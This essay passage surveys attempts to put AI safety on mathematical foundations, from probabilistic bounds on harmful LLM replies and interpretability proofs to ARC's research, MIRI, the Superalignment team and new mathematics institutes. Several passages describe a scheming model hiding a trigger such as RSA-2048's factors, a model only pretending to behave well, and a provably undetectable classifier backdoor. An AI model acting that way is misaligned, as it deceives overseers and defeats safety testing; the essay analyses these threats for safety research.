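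They tested BEAVER on five publicly downloadable models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the privacy task, the model had up to 16 tokens in which it might leak one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. In the other two, it had up to 32 tokens to continue a piece of code or text, and a program checked for insecure code or toxic language.

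A prompt counted as "risky" if the reply provably had more than a 10% chance of failing the check, and as "safe" if that chance was provably 10% or less. If neither was proved, the prompt stayed unclassified.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
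| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling did with the same budget, and used less than a quarter as many model runs. On insecure code, it found only 1.2 times as many. Each prompt took about two minutes.

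These are real proofs about a model 500 times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. But "safe" is a weak standard here, since few companies would release a chatbot that gave a toxic reply one time in ten. The bounds are usually too loose to prove a much stricter limit. In the toxicity task, an average of 22% to 39% of the probability remained unexplored, depending on the model.

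Longer replies make this much worse. If a model is 99% sure of each token, its most likely reply of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. BEAVER would have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of such replies before its limits were useful, a problem Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. For two of these, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task, and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed. When the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check, BEAVER still proved the final answer risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

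Each of BEAVER's bounds covers one prompt, one check, one set of weights and one randomness setting. Claims about many prompts are statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, and could be 95% confident that at least 42% of the collection for the privacy task was risky for every model. Even if all 300 prompts were safe, a tester could be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the collection was unsafe, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Such claims also don't cover attackers' prompts, which are not chosen at random from a tester's collection.

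### Proving that a model is unsafe

BEAVER starts with likely replies, so a very rare harmful reply can remain in the part it never explores. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for rare harmful replies. The researchers record a model's internal activity during harmful and harmless replies and calculate the average difference between the two. Their program then favours branches of the tree that are fairly likely and that resemble the harmful replies on this measure. The proof holds even if the measure is wrong, because the program adds up the probabilities of only the harmful replies it has found, and their total cannot exceed the true chance of harm.

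In one test, researchers asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, they proved that the chance of a forbidden answer was at least about four in ten million. Random sampling with the same budget produced no forbidden answers, so it showed only that the chance was at most about 5%, with 95% confidence.

The method's only upper limits, like that 5%, are statistical. Its proved limits are all lower limits, so they can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues rebuilt the method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did and proved none safe.

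The tests also show how crude a check for harm can be. When Nazeri and colleagues asked about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, their check flagged any answer that named Scapy, an ordinary networking tool, even if it warned that such hacking was illegal.

### Translating transformers into automata

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, also propose turning the network into something mathematicians already know how to analyse, in this case a weighted automaton. This is a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a text. Each move has a numerical weight, and the machine multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds the results. Computer scientists have standard methods for comparing such machines and checking their properties.

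The translation first rewrites attention as a calculation that updates running totals at each token. The published formula divides by one of these totals twice, but that is easy to correct. The translation then fills a table with the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, and compresses the table into an automaton. The main difficulty is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of up to two tokens already require about 10²⁰ entries.

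The construction covers a single attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real transformer. They expect any approach of this kind to face a similar trade-off between accuracy and computing time. A team with a year could not count on overcoming that trade-off.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about it without trying every input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what algorithm it has learned.

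Researchers trained tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer, one attention mechanism and roughly 8,000 weights. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer could run them all. This brute-force proof established an average accuracy of about 99.9%.

The networks had learned a simple method, in which attention picks out the largest number and the other weights copy it to the output. A proof that uses this knowledge can consider three numbers at a time and assume the worst about the fourth. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, and the proof still guaranteed an accuracy above 90%. Shorter proofs, which relied on simpler descriptions of the weights, guaranteed only about 80%, and the shortest guaranteed less than 50%. The guarantees fell because these proofs captured less of what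 the networks did, while the networks' actual accuracy stayed the same.

The guarantees weakened because small errors with no apparent pattern remained after the researchers had described the main mechanism. A proof must account for these errors because some input might make them all shift the output in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 leftover terms each raise or lower the output by 0.01. If their directions are random and independent, they typically add up to only about 0.3, because the total grows with the square root of the number of terms. In the worst case they add up to 10. A proof has to allow for that worst case, and in a deep network each layer's worst case feeds into the next.

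Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, has more than 100 million times as many weights as these networks, and nobody has an explanation of such a model that a proof could start from. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating why they misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

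Even a one-layer transformer can be hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied connections that have no useful effect on what the model does, or make it worse. These can appear when a network squeezes many concepts into a limited space. Some are large, so a person reading the weights could easily mistake them for part of the algorithm.

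Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that much of the apparent tangle in neural networks came from old designs and weak tools. With better designs, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image network were easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, a proof needs both a list of what each neuron responds to and a limit on everything the list leaves out.

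### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small American nonprofit, wants to explain how a system behaves without requiring a proof. Its founder, Paul Christiano, set out the idea with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A *heuristic argument* derives an estimate step by step from the structure of a system, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. For the 1,000 leftover terms, it would give about 0.3, whereas a proof has to allow for 10. Mathematicians reason this way when they predict how many twin prime pairs lie below a given number, and their predictions are very accurate.

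A heuristic argument is less certain than a proof, which stays valid once established, because it can fail as soon as somebody notices a connection it left out. If one unusual prompt gives all 1,000 terms the same sign, for example, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 30. So even if ARC had succeeded completely, it would not have produced a proved safety guarantee, though it might still have produced the best available estimate of the danger.

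ARC is especially interested in failures too rare for testing to find. In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal calculations worked better than random sampling, but searching for inputs that produced the rare output worked better still.

A 2026 result is stronger but concerns a simpler kind of network, with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), a critique by a mathematician who is moving into AI safety, calls it "a solid mathematical result". ARC's method follows the mean, the spread and a few finer features of the values in each layer, so it does not need to run the network on many inputs. For a single ReLU whose input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, the average output is

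*σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*.

Random sampling would need roughly 20,000 inputs to estimate that average to within about 1%. In wide enough networks, ARC's method reaches a given accuracy with substantially fewer operations than sampling. ARC is now running a competition, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to estimate the average outputs of random networks with eight layers of 256 units. According to the critique, the method can also be used to train networks, so it could make AI more capable as well as safer.

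Training creates structure that a random network lacks, so an estimator for a trained network would also need an explanation of that structure. ARC hopes to have a computer learn this explanation alongside the network. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters, which no person could read.

### The dispute over ARC's plan

Matolcsi (2025), a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the plan can work. One of his objections is that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because those words appear together in its training text. If a search for explanations allows that as a brute fact, it might also allow "the model behaves well when people ask it to", and so miss a model that is only pretending.

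In a 2026 reply under the post, someone who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, wrote that ARC had changed its position. It now wants to explain everything a network computes, and accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside. It also prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The new position answers the objection more clearly than the old one, but the writer concedes that it makes the plan much more ambitious. The writer added that ARC is looking for a way to align today's kind of AI, and cannot guarantee the alignment of later systems.

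Matolcsi also worries about deliberate triggers. A scheming model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The chance that a random input contains one of them is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be practically zero. The model could still turn dangerous once someone published the factors. ARC would therefore need the explanation to reveal the trigger. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) expects that a good enough explanation would help, because someone who knew *why* a model tells the truth in training could predict when it would stop.

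*ARC's research agenda* adds an objection about data. Michael Winer, who works on ARC's programme, had argued in June 2026 that researchers can safely learn about a model's inputs from samples, because nobody has optimised the outside world to fool them. But AI systems now write a growing share of what other AI systems read. The critique accepts that sampling still works on such data. Its concern is that the samples no longer show what people want, which ARC needs to know in order to define a good output. That is a fair point about a part of the plan that ARC itself considers neglected, and it leaves the work on estimation untouched. (LessWrong, the forum where the author submitted the critique, rejected it automatically under a rule against AI-written text. ARC had also turned the author down for a training programme.)

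The critic's larger doubt is whether any of this could produce a guarantee for a frontier model within the few years that probably remain. According to the critique, Matolcsi gives the full plan close to zero chance of working. Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

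## What has happened when leading theorists turned to AI safety?

ARC is one of several groups that have brought strong theorists into AI safety since 2012. The theorists have often done well when given an exact question, but have made little progress in turning "this powerful AI is safe" into one. New groups formed in 2026 to try again and have barely started.

### MIRI and the mathematics of ideal agents

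The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, tried first. In November 2012 it began inviting mathematicians and computer scientists to week-long workshops to work out how an ideally rational AI would reason about itself and other agents. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by an academic mathematician, recalls that MIRI's pitch in those years was that alignment looks like a programming problem but is "more of a math problem".

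The workshops produced real theorems, and one of the best, from April 2013, concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the workshop's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the result through a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

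Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. If a standard formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*.

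This FairBot may search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, later showed that two FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Thirteen years after the workshop, Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The method treats each probability as the price of a bet, and no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit at those prices. Mathematicians who had never heard of MIRI could admire this result, but it describes an idealised reasoner and gives no way to check a trained network.

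MIRI grew steadily more pessimistic about its own research. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that a newer line of work, mostly secret since 2017, had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It also parted with the team that worked on the theory of agents. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's current position that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly the current methods, and that an aggressive policy response could prevent it.

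MIRI employed only a handful of researchers at a time, and few of them were famous, so its record does not show that Fields medallists would fail. But it had about ten years, and its staff chose the problem themselves and thought about little else.

### A prize for an honest reporter

In December 2021 ARC published a puzzle about getting an AI to reveal what it has worked out. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief hung a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI's internal calculations might register the theft, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. ARC wanted a way to train an add-on, the "reporter", to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond was still there.

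People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates the AI's internal calculations into plain language. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give perfect answers on every case that people can check, so the training data cannot favour the first. They differ only when the video misleads everyone, which is when the answer matters. Any specification that refers to what an AI "believes" needs a solution to this problem.

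ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for promising proposals and took entries in January and February 2022. The rule was unusually clear for such a vague subject. Entrants described a training method, and ARC looked for a scenario in which it would produce the wrong reporter. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody solved the problem, and ARC went on to work on heuristic arguments, partly as another way of approaching it.

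A well-written puzzle and modest sums of money attracted many people within weeks. The prize was a poor test of sustained work by leading mathematicians, since most entrants spent days or weeks on it, whereas Colbourn's fellows would have had a year.

### Two attempts inside OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had said that only an irresistible puzzle would draw him in, joined OpenAI in June 2022. He planned to stay for a year but stayed for two. When he announced the move on his blog, he admitted that he did not know what his field, computational complexity theory, could contribute to AI safety.

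His main achievement was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that shows whether a language model wrote a text. The model gives each possible next token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, also gives each candidate a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

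This picks token *i* with probability exactly *p*ᵢ, so the watermark should not make the writing worse. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which anyone with the key can measure by adding up −ln(1 − *r*) over the text. Ordinary text scores 1 per token on average. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens each time, the average is 1.5. After 100 such choices, the total is about 150 instead of 100, and chance alone would usually move the total by only about 10.

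The scheme is elegant and works, though someone can remove the watermark by rewording the text with another program. OpenAI built a version but did not release it. Google put a related watermark into its Gemini chatbot.

Aaronson has also described his regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. He would report progress on watermarking, and Sutskever would encourage him and then ask how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson would reply that he was still thinking about it and had little progress to report. He solved the watermarking problem, which had an exact specification, but got almost nowhere with Sutskever's question, which lacked one. This is only one man's experience, but the comparison is useful because he worked on both problems for the same employer during the same two years.

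OpenAI's second attempt was much larger. On 5 July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. According to TIME, OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do most of the alignment research.

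The team's best-known experiment asked whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and GPT-4 learned from the labels. The researchers then calculated

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what GPT-4 reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 84% and the best possible score is 90%, the result is 24/30, or 80%. On language tasks the team's best method reached about that level. It did far worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their assistants.

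The team lasted ten months. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024. Leike, his co-leader, resigned the same week and wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune (2024) took Sutskever's statement to suggest that he was not leaving over safety, but Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to new products.

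Superalignment is weak evidence about mathematicians, because most of its members were machine-learning researchers who ran experiments. It is better evidence about how reliable sponsors are. The team had a famous leader, a four-year deadline and a public promise of resources, but OpenAI still ended the effort with more than three years left.

### The new groups

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. It was meant for the many mathematicians who wanted to help with AI safety but had no "clear entry point", and its main aim was to articulate guiding questions. The programme lists 30 talks and discussions, including seven by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy and one on interpretability by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. A session on 8 December, in the last week, was called "Making sense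 of alignment agendas". The lectures are a useful resource, but the organisers have announced no theorem about the safety of an AI system.

Several of the Sydney talks were about singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study why training finds some solutions and not others. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, whose best value is 0. If the penalty near 0 is *w*², it stays below 0.0001 over a range of weights 0.02 wide. If the penalty is *w*⁴, that range is 0.2 wide. The theory implies that, with enough data, an idealised learner will favour the wider range, which often corresponds to a simpler solution. It is still unclear how closely real training resembles that learner.

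Resolution is an AI safety startup that works on singular learning theory. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a researcher there used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a 1960s theorem on which the theory depends. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in computing. The company has used the proof to extend the theory, but this is groundwork and does not yet provide a guarantee about any network.

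In September 2026, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, published an invitation to colleagues that sorts open problems by mathematical field. Levine thinks mathematicians could define and measure three properties of AI systems: whether people can understand how they work inside, whether people can steer them, and whether they cooperate for the common good. While Levine was writing, Claude and GPT generated over 100 more pages of problems, which are in a public repository called MAIS. A newcomer can now find a problem within an hour, but someone still has to judge which problems matter for safety.

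One of the better problems starts from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose an AI doctor chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients who have a certain trait and 30% of those who don't, while treatment B cures half of each group. Researchers set the proportion of patients with the trait, *α*, and tell the AI what it is. As *α* rises, a competent AI switches from B to A when

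0.9*α* + 0.3(1 − *α*) = 0.5,

which happens at *α* = 1/3. The switching point therefore reveals something about how effective the AI takes the treatments to be, even if nobody can read its weights. Richens and Everitt proved that enough experiments of this kind recover a whole model of cause and effect.

That sounds close to the audited world model that a safety guarantee needs. But the theorem assumes that researchers can query the AI's exact policy without limit, and that the AI's decisions do not change the environment that determines its score. Levine asks how many experiments researchers would need if each revealed only one action. The assumption about the environment is the more serious limitation, because an AI that could cause a catastrophe would do it by changing its environment.

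The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which is independent of any company, is the closest thing so far to the gathering that Hassabis imagined. Jacob Tsimerman co-founded it within weeks of announcing, in July 2026, that he would join OpenAI. He said at the time that an AI laboratory was the best place to work on safety. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, was unimpressed by his move to OpenAI and wrote that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", as Sarah Rieger reported for the Canadian news site BetaKit.

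*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that MAISI starts with $10 million from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from the people who build the most advanced models. Tsimerman, its scientific director, is on leave from the University of Toronto. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reports whether he still works at OpenAI.

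MAISI will run seminars and working groups like a university department, and will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman says MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped". Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no research results yet.

RESI has none either. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. It has not yet chosen topics or leaders for its working groups, though it suggests modular designs and ways of checking work that people delegate to AI.

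The founders' earlier work shows what cryptographers can contribute to AI safety. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it. In the simplest version, the builder adds a component that checks barely noticeable details of the input for a digital signature and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key, so testers without the key will practically never trigger the backdoor. The theorem is exact and important, and it weakens the case for relying on testing to establish safety.

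RESI's answer to whether foundations can come fast enough is partly that they need not arrive all at once. Definitions and impossibility results can improve current systems along the way, and foundations are "hardest to build once a crisis has arrived". That is a good reason to start now, but not to expect a finished theory by a particular date. The backdoor theorem also suggests that some early results will show what cannot be done.

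| Attempt | Aim | People | Duration | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's mathematical research | A theory of how ideal agents reason | A few staff and workshop guests | About a decade from 2012 | Theorems about ideal agents, then a turn to policy |
| ARC's prize | A way to train an honest reporter | 197 proposals | Early 2022 | No solution |
| Aaronson at OpenAI | Uses of complexity theory in AI safety | One | 2022–24 | A watermark that OpenAI did not release |
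| Superalignment | Control of superintelligence | A team at OpenAI | 10 months of a planned 48 | Experiments, no solution |
| Sydney focus period | Guiding questions for mathematicians | Three organisers and visiting speakers | Six weeks in 2025 | Lectures |
| Levine's invitation | Open problems for each field | Anyone | From September 2026 | A list of questions |
| MAISI | Precise methods for measuring AI risk | Up to 30 professors at a time | First full semester in January 2027 | None |
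| RESI | Systems that are safe by design | Three founders and visitors | Just starting | None |

### Does mathematical talent transfer?

Yudkowsky's objection to paying celebrated geniuses, which Colbourn quotes at length, is mainly about feedback. People become famous in fields where others can quickly tell whether a result is right, and they may do less well without that feedback. Yudkowsky adds that neither newcomers to alignment nor the people who fund them can tell good work from bad. If this is right, a year of fellowships could produce many impressive papers without anyone knowing whether any of them helped.

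Colbourn replied that leading alignment researchers could choose the fellows, and that someone should at least run the experiment. He conceded that excellence in one field does not always carry over to another, citing Michael Jordan, the basketball star who never became a top baseball player. Having experts choose the fellows would help with recruitment but would not settle how to judge their work, because the experts disagree about which research is useful.

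Yudkowsky and Soares have supported a similar scheme for interpretability. According to the companion site to their book, If Anyone Builds It, they urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field, partly because "existing, proven researchers could readily jump in". So the objection applies mainly to work where nobody can say what counts as progress. They would still spend the billion, although they guess that interpretability is only 1/50 to 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be.

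Tsimerman sees the lack of answers as a reason to bring in mathematicians, who he says are "extremely comfortable" working without them. Research mathematicians do work without answers, but they usually know the question, and they can tell from a proof when they have finished. Some are good at inventing the right definitions. Goldwasser did this for encryption as a graduate student, which may be the best reason to take RESI seriously. Inventing definitions is a rarer skill than solving hard problems, and a Fields medalist does not necessarily have it.

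Several people who have tried to work on the problems doubt that these problems are ready for mathematicians. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* considers many of them ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician replied, "that's also my feeling". The commenter's example is an agent that considers what would happen if its program gave a different output. The program's output is a mathematical fact, so the agent is reasoning about something impossible, like a world where 7 is even. Someone has to settle the philosophical question of what such reasoning should look like before anyone can prove theorems about it. The commenter also worries that making a problem exact enough to solve can remove its relevance to AI.

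Another commenter, apparently the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is even more pessimistic. He thinks that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem, and that it isn't feasible to direct newcomers to the parts that matter.

The mathematician Xiaoyu He thinks that many unsolved safety problems are mathematical, but he worries that his colleagues cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles", as he writes in a passage quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). They could easily do this during a pause, because 100 pages of puzzles are already available.

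Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls offering little beyond the first arguments that occur to anyone. The recording was never released. Although he does not consider himself an expert, he joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel in 2026 and has been reading about the subject since. His account fits Yudkowsky's claim that brilliant outsiders don't know where the difficulties are, but it also shows that they can recognise this and start learning.

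Paul Christiano is the best counterexample to the pessimists. He trained in theoretical computer science, attended MIRI's first workshop, and in 2017 led research on training an AI from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. The method gives each attempt a score *r* and assumes that a person prefers *A* to *B* with probability

e^*r*(*A*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*)).

A computer fits the scores to people's choices, then trains the AI to score highly. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and AI companies later used the same approach to turn language models into helpful chatbots. So a theorist changed how AI companies train their models, but he did it with experiments, and the method comes with no proof that the resulting system is safe.

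In research more broadly, work tends to have less impact the further people move from what they did before, according to a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents by Ryan Hill and colleagues. The same was true of scientists who turned to Covid-19 in 2020. This is some reason not to expect someone's first year in a new field to be their best, though it does not predict how any particular mathematician would do, because people who change fields may differ from those who stay and citations are a crude measure of value.

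### The cost of moving people

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has measured how much money it takes to redirect scientists. America's National Institutes of Health sometimes reserves grants for topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers compared those topics with scientists' earlier work to see how far scientists would move from that work for a larger grant. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money. The extra cost may still have been worthwhile, because the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists.

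A number theorist who takes up AI alignment makes a much bigger change than a biologist who applies for a grant in a neighbouring field, so Myers's result seems to support Colbourn's case for enormous salaries. But the money needed to persuade someone to switch also depends on what they would give up, and AI has reduced that. Gowers reports that Tsimerman left mathematics because he feared AI and believed the kind of research he enjoyed had little future. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes mathematicians in a similar mood, who respond to warnings about AI by asking what they should do now.

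Recruitment has been far cheaper than Colbourn expected. If MAISI spent its whole $10 million on one semester for 30 professors, each would cost about $333,000. At Colbourn's rate of $5 million a year, each would cost $2.5 million for half a year, more than seven times as much. For younger researchers, the Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI in Toronto has advertised fellowships with AI safety mentors at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

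Universities could make moving even easier. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends flexible leave and joint appointments so people can work elsewhere without giving up their posts. It also calls for universities, companies and governments to form partnerships that include work on AI safety.

AI companies are also recruiting leading theorists, and many of the jobs have nothing to do with safety. The forum post's author says leading mathematicians are joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction risk for five minutes. The author would settle for persuading some of them not to join, which seems much easier than turning them into alignment researchers, and estimates that private conversations have convinced about 20 people to take the risk seriously. A development pause might help, since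 companies that could not train stronger models would have less reason to hire mathematicians.

Tsimerman does not present mathematics as a substitute for a pause. Gowers writes that Tsimerman is "the first to admit" that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. Tsimerman also welcomed an open letter in which AI company employees called for the means to pause or slow development in the United States. He argues for the mathematical work on the grounds that everyone should do what they can. Gowers adds that if mathematicians reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right for a population of eight billion, but nobody has evidence that mathematicians would reduce the risk by that much, or at all.

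MAISI also indicates how long it takes to assemble people who are already willing. Tsimerman announced it in early September 2026 with funding in place, and its first full semester starts about four months later. A six-month pause beginning on the day of the announcement would end in early March 2027, about two months after the visiting professors started work.

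## Do AI theorem provers change the timetable?

In weeks, AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs that would have taken people years. Any safety project that already has an exact statement to prove should therefore go much faster. The most ambitious guarantees don't have such a statement yet, so AI provers speed up work on them much less.

### From years to weeks

In early August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set copies of its model Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, but nobody had written it out in enough detail for a computer to check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading an effort to do so since 2024, which mathematicians expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more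 than five times as much as Mathlib, the main library of computer-checked mathematics. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next. According to a technical write-up by Anthropic, people wrote "no mathematics and no Lean" apart from a one-line statement of the theorem.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a platform that kept a map of all the statements and their dependencies, so that many agents could work in parallel. Buzzard notes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the agents also had a good plan to follow, a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument.

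In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which had taken about 100 mathematicians several decades to prove. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formalization took 24 days and is 43.1 million lines long. Axiom's staff directed the agents more closely than Peng had. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of whom worked on the mathematics. The team had to resolve 34 notable problems with the published proof, and it avoided the most serious one by using a different argument.

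Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new. This 167-year-old conjecture limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November. A week before the release, forecasts on Metaculus still pointed to 2035. The Riemann hypothesis, which Hassabis had once told Tao was less pressing than AI safety, turned out to be the easier problem.

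| Computer-checked proof | Time | People | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (2014) | 11 years | 22 authors | 500,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | 11 days | One researcher giving occasional directions | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups (October 2026) | 24 days | 31 named contributors | 43.1 million |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | About six weeks, including finding the proof | One mathematician | 17 million |

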